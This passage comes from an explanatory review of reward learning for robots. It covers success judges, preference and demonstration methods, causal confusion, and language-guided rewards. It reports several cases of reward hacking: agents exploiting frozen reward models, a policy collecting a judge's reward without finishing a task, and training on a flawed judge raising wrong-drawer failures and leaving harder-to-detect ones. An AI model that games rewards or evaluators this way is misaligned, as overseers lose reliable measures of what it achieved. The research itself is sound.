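A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return from each moment onwards. In a successful episode, the return is minus the number of steps remaining. The learner computes the advantage of a stretch of behaviour, which is the reward during the stretch plus the value at its end, minus the value at its start. If the network predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot did better than predicted. If the robot instead drops something during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 200, the advantage is −50 − 200 + 100 = −150.

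Each action in the policy's training data carries the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. This lets the policy learn from both good and bad actions without confusing them, and at test time it receives the "positive" text. Actions in a useful stretch of a failed episode can still be labelled positive. Amin and colleagues compared this method with two others on the same laundry data. One, which gives poor actions less weight, produced a much slower policy. The other, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also did worse.

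Labelled practice and corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version fine-tuned on demonstrations. A narrower test used labels without corrections or new demonstrations. The demonstration-trained policy often folded a shirt wrongly from one starting position, so raters counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy met this standard 97% of the time. Later work on such models, including *ExToken* (2026), also assumes one success or failure signal per episode.

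With one label per episode, credit can still go to the wrong step. A 200-second espresso attempt contains 10,000 commands, because the robot receives 50 per second. The value function narrows down where the mistake happened by comparing many episodes, but it can only use what the cameras and joint sensors register. If the robot locks a part in place badly and coffee spills a minute later, the value may not fall until the spill, and training then penalizes the later actions instead.

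Human corrections make it harder for success labels to keep a learned reward on task. Amin and colleagues mark every correction as positive, which is reasonable only if the operator always responds well. In HIL-SERL, long corrections that repeatedly end in success can make the value function too optimistic, especially early in training. It then assigns high values to the states before a rescue, even though the robot could not have finished from them alone. Luo and colleagues therefore advise against such corrections and report faster improvement when the operator makes specific ones and otherwise lets the robot explore.

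### How often do general-purpose judges accept failures?

Each classifier discussed so far judges only one task. Vision-language models, which take images and text together, could judge any task that someone can describe, but they can make basic errors. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot opened a drawer as asked.

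A stricter threshold helps somewhat, though it can also reject more real successes. *VLAW* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model labeled too many failed attempts as successes when it answered simply "yes" or "no". Counting an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how familiar the robot is. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model of the same name on 52,598 episode records. The model uses an instruction and ten frames of video to judge whether an attempt succeeded. On a familiar type of robot, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%. On labs and robots absent from its robot-specific training, it was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model Chen started from. Its probabilities were also less reliable there, which matters when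 log p is the reward. Some videos are hard for people to judge too, and a human rater could not decide the outcome in 65 of 200 clips from public robot datasets. Chen evaluated RoboJev on recorded attempts but did not train a policy with it.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judge models accepted failures as successes on simulated stacking and tray-placement tasks. A model with 8 billion parameters accepted about 21% of failures, and one with 27 billion accepted about 10%. Such averages help compare judges but can hide the errors that training will amplify.

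### Success and mistakes can rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the Luo and Xu of HIL-SERL) gives the clearest evidence of this problem. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer, a general visual reward model. Across five training runs, success rose from 17% to 27% on average, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed also rose, from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's true measure of completion instead raised success by about 14 percentage points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. RoboReward-8B, another general reward model, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

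Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that hardly moved a drawer, which are easy to score low. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, it gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Luo and colleagues conclude that it recognised the type of task but not the object.

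A formula explains why both outcomes grew. When training also penalises departures from the starting policy, the best new policy satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Luo and colleagues found average scores of 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining attempts. If we treat every attempt as having its group's average score and set β to 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. These figures are close to the measured ones. Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its score is above the average, so a mistake can grow even if the reward model correctly ranks it below success.

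This suggests checking the reward model before training by running the starting policy, labelling its attempts, and seeing whether the model scores a recognisable mistake above the attempts it could replace. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of them were made before training. It works only for mistakes that someone has thought to label.

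Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without labels. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. On a real arm, policies trained with the original Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer and failed in 24% of trials, compared with 11% for policies trained with the repaired reward. Success rates were nearly equal. The repair requires a simulator and an instruction that names every object the robot should move.

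### Fewer failures, but harder ones to see

A judge can also become less sensitive without being exploited. In Guan and colleagues' simulation, a robot had to place a cube in a tray. A common failure was the hover, where the robot still held the cube above the tray floor. A low front camera showed the gap under the cube when the cube was above the tray's rim, but the gap could be hidden when the cube was lower. In a separate test, the 27-billion-parameter judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it.

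In the main experiment, the researchers trained the robot only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the judge had no influence on the policy. Success averaged 97.0%, compared with 66.8% for an untrained policy. Hovers fell from 15.9% to 1.8% of attempts, and hovers that the judge accepted fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. But the judge accepted 50.0% of the hovers that remained, compared with 31.1% before, because more of them were below the rim. Part of this shift also appeared when the researchers refitted the controller without selecting successes, so improvement at the task does not fully explain it.

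The robot was clearly safer to rely on, since it made far fewer undetected errors. But using an old error rate for the judge is risky, because it can understate how often the robot fails. Out of 1,000 attempts, the trained robot would hover about 18 times and the judge would catch 9. Someone who still believed the judge missed 31% of hovers would infer from those 9 catches that there were only 13 hovers. Guan and colleagues recommend testing a judge on failures from the current policy and on cases close to the boundary of success. VICE and active questions do something similar during training by repeatedly adding the policy's latest states to the classifier's data.

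### Labels that judge only the result

Better images and fresher labels do not help if the label covers only the final outcome. In the mug example, routes A, B and C all count as successes because they all deliver the mug. The reward of Amin and colleagues subtracts a point for every step, so the robot would choose A, the shortest route, which passes the laptop. Demonstrations of route B might steer the policy toward B at first, but the robot would earn more reward by switching to A, since the labels count both as successes.

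In the drawer experiment, an attempt that opens the right drawer counts as a success even if it also disturbs the wrong one. With the simulator's perfectly accurate completion reward, the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 5.0 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6. The other 3.4 points were attempts that opened both drawers and so counted as successes. The reward contained nothing to prevent the 5-point rise, though the rise is only just distinguishable from zero.

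A broader definition of success can cover such cases. Physical Intelligence's raters judge several aspects of each episode, and the company combines their judgments into one label. The collar experiment shows that a stricter standard can remove a specific fault. But raters must know what to look for and see the whole attempt. Someone who sees only a final photograph of the mug on its coaster, as in Singh and colleagues' questions, cannot tell whether the mug passed over the laptop on the way.

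## How do preferences and demonstrations correct each other?

Two deliveries that both put the mug on its coaster get the same success label, but a preference can still distinguish them because the person compares the runs themselves and may choose the one that stayed away from the laptop. Preferences can also rank runs that no demonstrator showed, including the agent's own mistakes.

Each preference a person gives carries little information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour. Early in training, the person often has to choose between two useless runs. Demonstrations get the agent to useful behaviour quickly, and preferences can then correct what the demonstrators did badly or add what they never did. The combination has often beaten either signal alone, but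 a learned reward can predict nearly all of people's choices and still train a policy that fails.

### Turning choices into a reward

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links choices between pairs to a score for each item:

P(run 1 preferred to run 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two runs. This is the maximum-entropy IRL formula with only two trajectories to choose from. If the returns are equal, each run has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one return is two points higher, that run has an 88% chance. The learner adjusts the reward to minimise the sum of −log P over all the choices people made.

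In the mug example, the demonstration of route B fitted both reward X, which penalises exposing the laptop, and reward Y, which rewards passing near a person. Suppose someone compares route A, the short one past the laptop, with route C, the long one that avoids it. Under X, the returns of A and C are −10 and −8, so they should choose C 88% of the time. Under Y, the returns are −4 and −8, so they should choose C only 1.8% of the time. A choice of C is therefore about 49 times as likely under X as under Y, even though the demonstrator took neither route.

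### Comparing clips while the agent learns

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and preferences in nine Atari games, without giving the agent the score. The agent first imitates three to nine recorded episodes from an expert game tester. It then plays, and an annotator compares pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. A neural network fits a reward to these choices, the agent trains on that reward, and the annotator compares new clips of the agent's latest play. The demonstrations stay in the agent's training data throughout.

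The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, and the smallest was about 1,100. In most runs, the annotator was a program that chose according to the game's true reward.

The combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations mattered most where the agent had to explore for a long time before scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress with preferences alone. In Q\*bert, demonstrations with about 1,100 comparisons gave better results than 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

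Preferences corrected the demonstrations in Enduro, a racing game in which the expert averaged only 641 points. Agents trained on the full set of comparisons without demonstrations scored about 1,600, while agents that also learned from the expert scored about 1,200. Gradually removing the imitation term from training improved results in Enduro but hurt them in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent still needed the expert's guidance.

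To test what happens when the comparisons stop, Ibarz and colleagues also froze the final reward model from a successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals because they learned behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. During normal training, an annotator sees clips of such behaviour soon after it becomes common and can mark them as worse. The researchers found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. Repeated comparisons therefore correct the reward model during training, as the repeated success labels of Singh and colleagues did when the robot found false positives.

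### Starting from demonstrations and choosing the questions

Thousands of comparisons are rarely practical with a physical robot. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, developed a method called DemPref that needs far fewer. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, and it keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights w. The demonstrations determine the initial distribution:

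belief(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(β × total return of the demonstrations under w)

When β is small, the demonstrations have little effect on the learner's belief. After each question, the learner multiplies its belief in each set of weights by the probability of the person's answer under those weights, so weights that predicted the answer become more likely.

In simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm, one demonstration and 10 questions gave as accurate a reward as 30, 35 and 20 questions alone, respectively. Using three demonstrations instead of one helped with landing and, early on, with driving, but worsened the results for the arm. Palan and colleagues attribute the worse arm results to lower-quality demonstrations, since several poor demonstrations make the learner more confident in the wrong weights. One remedy is to include the demonstration as an option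 in the first question and the person's latest favourite in each later one. This helped most when the demonstration was poor.

Fifteen people also taught a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with IRL, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. Many struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. In tests, the IRL robot often did not try to reach the target because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in one test set-up. Participants judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task. They did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about the 45 seconds it took to generate each question.

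The original DemPref looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that showing the same run twice meets this aim perfectly, because the answer is a coin toss, but teaches the learner nothing. Their version chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = (learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's average uncertainty when answering)

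Suppose the learner considers rewards X and Y equally likely. If it asks the person to choose between two copies of route B, the learner's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If it asks about A and C, the learner's uncertainty is 0.99 bits, but the person would usually find the choice easy, with an average uncertainty of 0.33 bits, so the gain is 0.66 bits. In user studies, people found questions chosen this way easier to answer, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers.

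Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, under their model, collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as asking the questions first. The learner can then ask about what the demonstrations left uncertain. In simulations, the advantage of this order was small but consistent. The learner stops asking when no question is worth the resources it would use, such as the person's time. The approach depends on engineers listing the right features in advance.

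### Ranking the demonstrations themselves

Comparisons can also make poor demonstrations useful. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, in which a person ranks demonstrations from worst to best and the learner fits a reward that gives higher-ranked ones higher returns. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which limits the agent to the demonstrator's level of skill. A ranking provides evidence about what makes one run better than another, so the agent can try to improve on the best run in the same ways. It also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would give every demonstration the same return.

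In tests on simulated robots that had to move forward quickly, the demonstrations came from an agent at different stages of training and were ranked by their true returns. Some tests used only the nine worst demonstrations. To get enough data from these, T-REX compared 5,000 random pairs of 50-step fragments and labeled the fragment from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, which is not always correct. Across the robot tasks and a set of Atari games, agents trained with T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

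Extrapolation can also go wrong. If the better mug deliveries in a ranking were also the faster ones, the learner could learn that faster is always better, and the robot would then move faster than in any demonstration and spill the drink.

### Training on all the feedback at once

When a learner trains first on demonstrations and then on preferences, the second stage can erase what it learned in the first. In Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues' agents performed much worse after preference training than agents trained only by imitation. This problem disappeared when the researchers also generated comparisons automatically, by pairing the agent's early clips with demonstration clips and labeling the demonstration clips as better.

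LEOPARD (Brown, Ek and Mullins) extends this idea to several kinds of feedback by expressing them all as partial orderings of runs. A preference ranks one clip above another. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done, and failed demonstrations rank below it. If a person has ranked the demonstrations within either group, LEOPARD uses that ranking too. It extends an earlier model that treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options.

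For each run i in an ordering, the model computes

P(i) = exp(βRᵢ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + sum of exp(βRₖ) over every run k ranked below i)

where β reflects how reliable the source of the feedback is. With a single run below i and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If a demonstration has a return of 3 and two attempts by the agent have returns of 1 and 0, P is 20.1 / 23.8, or 84%. The likelihood of all the feedback is the product of these probabilities. The learner minimises its negative logarithm, plus a term that discourages sudden changes in reward from one step to the next.

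If this loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward agrees with every comparison in the data. The loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, so each term must be below log 2. Every P(i) is then above one half, which is possible only if run i has a higher return than each run ranked below it.

Simpler formulas can lack this guarantee. Suppose a robot is standing still and the demonstrations show walking and running, with running ranked higher. If the loss compares the robot's behaviour with the demonstrations as a group, a high score for running can keep the loss low even if walking scores below standing. Starting to walk would then lower the robot's reward, so it might never learn to run.

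This condition is hard to meet, however, because the total must stay below 0.69 no matter how many comparisons there are. A person who answers the same question twice and gives opposite answers adds at least 1.39. The guarantee also covers only the runs in the data, so the reward may still be wrong about behaviour that nobody has ranked.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 random seeds for each setting. All the feedback was synthetic. Agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, and a program used the true reward to make noisy choices between clips. The first baseline was adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), which combines a preference loss with a classifier like GAIL's. The second was maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network, followed by training on preferences. The table shows the average final return under the true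 reward, using each baseline's best setting for each task.

| Task | LEOPARD | AILP | IRL, then preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,650 | 25 | 1,540 |
| Cliff walking | 670 | −172 | 1 |
| Lunar lander | −140 | −684 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 150 | −766 |

LEOPARD won every task by a wide margin, but the size of that margin is hard to interpret. The researchers used a reduced version of AILP, without its initial exploration phase or its method for choosing questions. In cliff walking, they also excluded runs with extremely low returns, removing 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and 7 of the 16 runs for the best setting of IRL followed by preferences.

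The ant results are consistent with preference training undoing what was learned from demonstrations. IRL alone scored 1,780 in its best setting, but IRL followed by preference training scored only −766. However, the combined method had half as many demonstrations, which could also explain the drop.

The researchers then gave LEOPARD different mixes of feedback. Mixed settings used less of each type, so adding preferences meant having fewer demonstrations.

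| Feedback | Half-cheetah | Cliff walking | Lunar lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Preferences and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mix was best on every task, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Preferences with good demonstrations came first or second on three of the four tasks. Failed demonstrations seemed to help in cliff walking, where falling off is an obvious mistake to show, but scores on the half-cheetah and ant tasks were much lower with them.

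### Finding the moments that mattered

Demonstrations can also help a learner work out why a person preferred a clip. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only each clip's total reward, so a reward spread almost evenly over all the steps can predict the choices well. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports such flat rewards from a standard preference method applied to a box-closing task. An agent trained on a flat reward gets little guidance about which actions to improve.

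Their method, SPW, measures the distance d from each step in a clip to the most similar step in a demonstration. It then gives the step the weight

exp(−d/τ) / (sum of exp(−d/τ) over all steps in the clip)

where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the steps most like the expert's. The weighted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula.

With one demonstration and 200 comparisons, SPW succeeded in 69% of attempts on average across eight simulated manipulation tasks. The standard preference method succeeded in 42%, and the best of four other preference methods in 56%. None of these five methods used a demonstration, so part of the gain comes from having more information. Weighting by similarity can also give little weight to the step that made the person reject a clip, such as one in which the robot spills a drink, because nothing in a good demonstration resembles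 it.

### When people judge the wrong thing

Simulated raters choose using the true reward, but people can make mistakes or judge by a different goal. Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to compare Atari clips. Agents trained on the contractors' choices did better than those trained on simulated choices in only one game, Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. Simulated errors at these rates had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

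Some of the contractors' judgments consistently differed from the game's scoring, so collecting more of them would not have removed the error. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which do not reduce the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably because they showed the whole route to a reward.

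### Correct predictions from the wrong features

Even error-free choices can lead to a bad reward if something irrelevant tends to accompany good behaviour. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a related example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent trained there may learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

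In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem on three simulated robot tasks. They produced runs of varying quality by adding noise to an expert policy, and a program compared the runs using the true reward. The learner received 52,326 comparisons per task, far more than a person would probably provide.

| Task | Unseen choices predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
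|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In these failures, the learned reward itself was wrong. It gave the failing policy a higher return than it gave the policy trained on the true reward, so poor policy training does not explain the failures.

In the reaching task, fast joint movement coincided with slightly higher reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun. In the feeding task, nearly every run approached the mouth from the front. The learner therefore rewarded a smaller *signed* distance to the mouth, which becomes negative on the far side, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

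The feeding data had almost no examples that could separate "close to the mouth" from "as far back as possible". The mug example has the same problem. Routes A and C both stay away from people, so no number of comparisons between them can reveal c, the value of passing near someone. Comparing B and C can, because their returns differ by 2 + c. Active questioning helps the learner find such pairs, but only for features it already represents.

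Changing the inputs fixed some of the failures. Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. In the scratching task, neither more comparisons nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input recording whether the robot had scratched successfully.

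Tien and colleagues also varied how the simulated raters behaved. Some chose at random more often when two runs were close, some gave less weight to early events, some skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, and some gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The learned rewards still predicted unseen choices accurately, but the policies trained on them became much worse. Some rewards that predicted 99.5% of choices produced worse policies than rewards that were learned from less data and predicted 98.5%. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor test of a learned reward, and training a new policy on the reward is a better one.

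Raters made all these comparisons before the policy was trained, so none of them compared spinning with reaching. Repeating the comparisons during training, as Ibarz and colleagues did, would have made that possible. Tien and colleagues instead penalised the policy for leaving the training data, but the agent exploited the penalty too and performance fell further.

New comparisons cannot help if the reward model lacks the relevant information. In another feeding test, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts when the reward model could observe the food and in 4.0% when it could not. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the policy did not need to observe it. But a reward model that could not observe the food could not learn that spilling was the reason for a rejection, and the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth after dropping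 the food.

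## What can a sentence of instruction settle that demonstrations cannot?

A preference shows which of two runs a person liked better, but not why. A sentence such as "stay away from the laptop" gives the reason, and it also applies to rooms and routes that nobody has recorded. Demonstrations can then supply what the sentence leaves out, such as how far away is far enough. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes demonstrations as showing how to act and language as specifying what is important.

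Language is most useful for ruling out features that only happened to accompany good behaviour. It is less reliable when the wording is vague, because the language model that interprets it may fill the gaps in ways the user did not intend.

### Marking the parts of the state that matter

Masked IRL learns a single reward function for many users. The function takes a state and an instruction, so it can reward closeness to the table for one user and distance from the laptop for another. In the experiments, a robot arm carries a mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. Nineteen numbers describe each state: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the person's and the laptop's positions, and one for the table's height.

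Before training, a language model reads the instruction and a description of these numbers. It marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0), and the list of marks is the mask. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The learner then minimises

total loss = IRL loss + λ × masking loss

The IRL loss is the usual maximum-entropy one, −log of the probability of the demonstrations, given their instructions. The masking loss is the average over demonstrations of

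sum over states s and numbers j of (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is the mark for number j, the noise is a random value between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight on the masking loss. A relevant number has mⱼ = 1, so its term is zero and the reward can depend on it freely. Suppose the instruction concerns only the laptop, but the reward rises by 0.5 for each unit further to the right the person stands. Adding noise of 0.6 to that coordinate changes the reward by 0.3, and training pushes this change towards zero. In the earlier mug example, requiring the reward to ignore the person would rule out reward Y.

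A simpler method, hard masking, sets the numbers marked irrelevant to zero before they reach the reward function. If the mask is wrong, the learner loses that information completely. The masking loss only penalizes the reward function for using those numbers, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask.

### How much the masks helped

Hwang and colleagues simulated users who cared about up to five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained the reward on 40 of these and briefly fine-tuned it on 30 others. They then measured its win rate, or how often it picked the better of two unseen trajectories. The baseline used the same network and instructions but no masks.

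Masked IRL outperformed the baseline by up to 15%, and the baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Hard masking also beat the baseline when the masks were correct, but it did poorly with masks from the language model, especially when there were more demonstrations. The masking loss still helped with the language model's masks.

For the experiment on a real robot arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by guiding the arm by hand. The researchers used each learned reward to choose a trajectory from a test set and measured how far that trajectory fell short of the best one in the set. Compared with the baseline, Masked IRL reduced this shortfall by 59.4% with correct masks and by 44.8% with the language model's masks, so mask errors removed less than half of the benefit.

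These tests were fairly easy. The learned reward only had to choose among existing trajectories, so no policy could exploit its errors the way policies did in Tien and colleagues' work. Every nonzero weight had the same size, so a clear instruction came close to stating the whole preference. The experiments don't show how well demonstrations supply the amounts an instruction leaves out, such as how long a detour the robot should take to avoid the laptop. The prompt also helped, because it included the direction of the gripper's axis and advice to measure distance from a person horizontally. A new task would need new hints of this kind.

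### Working out what "stay away" means

People often give incomplete instructions. "Stay away" leaves out the object, and "table" leaves out what to do about it. To fill in the missing part, Hwang and colleagues give a language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the demonstration keeps further from the table than the shortest path does, the model expands "stay away" to "stay away from the table". If the demonstration avoids two objects, the model can return two instructions, and the learner trains on both.

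The researchers tested this on six preferences for staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The model's answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The results table shows how clarification affected the masks.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |
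| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers, but it did not recover the relevant ones that the masks had missed. These omissions matter more because they train the reward to ignore something the user cares about, while an extra number leaves the learner with some unnecessary ambiguity. The language model never omitted a relevant number when the instruction was clear.

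On preferences absent from training, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than the baseline with vague ones. This figure combines the effects of masking and clarification. It may also be slightly too high, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

### Finding a feature that nobody mentioned

The comparison with a shortest path builds on Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. Their method, ALGAE, uses the contrast to find features that the reward lacks:

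1. IRL fits a reward to the demonstrations, at first with distance to the goal as the only feature.
2. A planner finds the best trajectory under that reward.
3. If this trajectory differs from the demonstration, a language model compares the two, names one feature that explains the difference and writes code to compute it.
4. IRL fits the weights again with the new feature included.

The language model thus proposes features that might matter, and the demonstrations determine their weights. In one test, a simulated arm carried coffee to new goals, and the missing feature was distance from the laptop. On a scale from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best, ALGAE scored 0.90. A language model that chose both the features and the weights alone scored 0.63, and IRL on the raw state scored 0.40. But when the missing feature was distance from the person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and the language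 model alone scored 0.67. ALGAE also used the true features to decide when to stop, which a robot in someone's home could not do.

In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for preferences that the instruction omits. When a person behaves differently in two scenes and the instruction does not explain why, a language model suggests reasons and gives each a probability. If no reason is clearly the most probable, the robot asks the person. The language model's general knowledge can suggest that someone wants to keep a can away from electronics, but it cannot identify their favourite object.

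Even when the language model finds the right reason, it may state it too narrowly or too broadly. A person who keeps coffee away from a laptop might want the robot to avoid laptops, or to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the broader intent by contrasting demonstrations with ordinary paths, and then to match new objects to familiar ones based on that intent. If the intent is "pack art supplies", the existing reward treats modelling clay like the paintbrush in the demonstrations and ignores a toothbrush. Compared with the next-best matching method, GIFT improved the win rate by 20% on two complex tasks and 7% on two simpler ones. However, the language model varied unpredictably in how broadly it stated the intent, and GIFT has no way to abstain when it is unsure.

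### Letting demonstrations correct the code

A language model can also write the whole reward as a program, which people can read and check. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports that first drafts often contain syntax errors or refer to variables that do not exist, so its method generates several candidates and filters out the invalid ones. Valid code can still reward the wrong thing. In *medR* (2026), language models wrote rewards for choosing medical treatments, and the results were consistently suboptimal. One reward for treating sepsis scored well on the study's survival measure but poorly on competence, which suggests the agent was pursuing survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

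*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to find and fix such errors. A language model writes several reward programs from expert and random trajectories, without a description of the task. The learner scores each program with AIRL's classifier loss, which favours programs that give expert states higher rewards than other states. The language model then revises the better programs, using examples of states that they scored wrongly. In some tasks, *GRACE* also trains an agent on the best program and adds its runs to the negative examples.

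With eight expert trajectories per task, GRACE worked well on many simple grid games. Its agents reached a red ball among distractors every time, compared with 35% for GAIL, which had 2,000 trajectories. The learned programs distinguished expert states from the others perfectly on all 20 games, but this did not guarantee a useful reward. In a game about opening a matching door, agents succeeded 35% of the time with the learned program and 79% with the true reward. GRACE also did worse than GAIL on a simulated humanoid, perhaps because the humanoid's state is a long list of numbers that is hard for a language model to interpret.

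Other systems divide the work differently. In *ELEMENTAL* (2024), the model writes only the features, IRL sets their weights, and the model revises the features after comparing the robot's behaviour with the demonstration. *RAPID* (2026) turns one visual demonstration and a description into a task specification and a simulated environment for checking it. A coding agent then writes and refines a robot program that includes constraints on how objects relate to each other.

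Demonstrations can correct the wording of an instruction. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) start with a vision-language model that judges from video whether a robot has finished its task. In a nut-assembly task, the model often reported success too early, and the policy trained on its judgements collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

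To fix this, the researchers cut a few labelled demonstrations into clips that end before or after success. A second model repeatedly rewrites the instruction, and the search keeps each version that raises

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The small weight reflects the greater danger of false positives, but it means that an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00. An instruction that makes it accept every success and 2% of unfinished clips is far more useful but scores only 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely moves on from a reject-everything instruction, so they run it several times and keep the best result. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better than those trained with other vision-language rewards.

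### When the words point to the wrong thing

An instruction cannot settle anything if the model does not use it. Robometer's scores fell to about 0.01 when Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", but it could not distinguish which drawer an instruction named. Robot policies can have the same fault. A policy that *LangForce* (2026) trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a version with them. The scene alone usually indicated the task, so success in familiar scenes was weak evidence that the policy used language.

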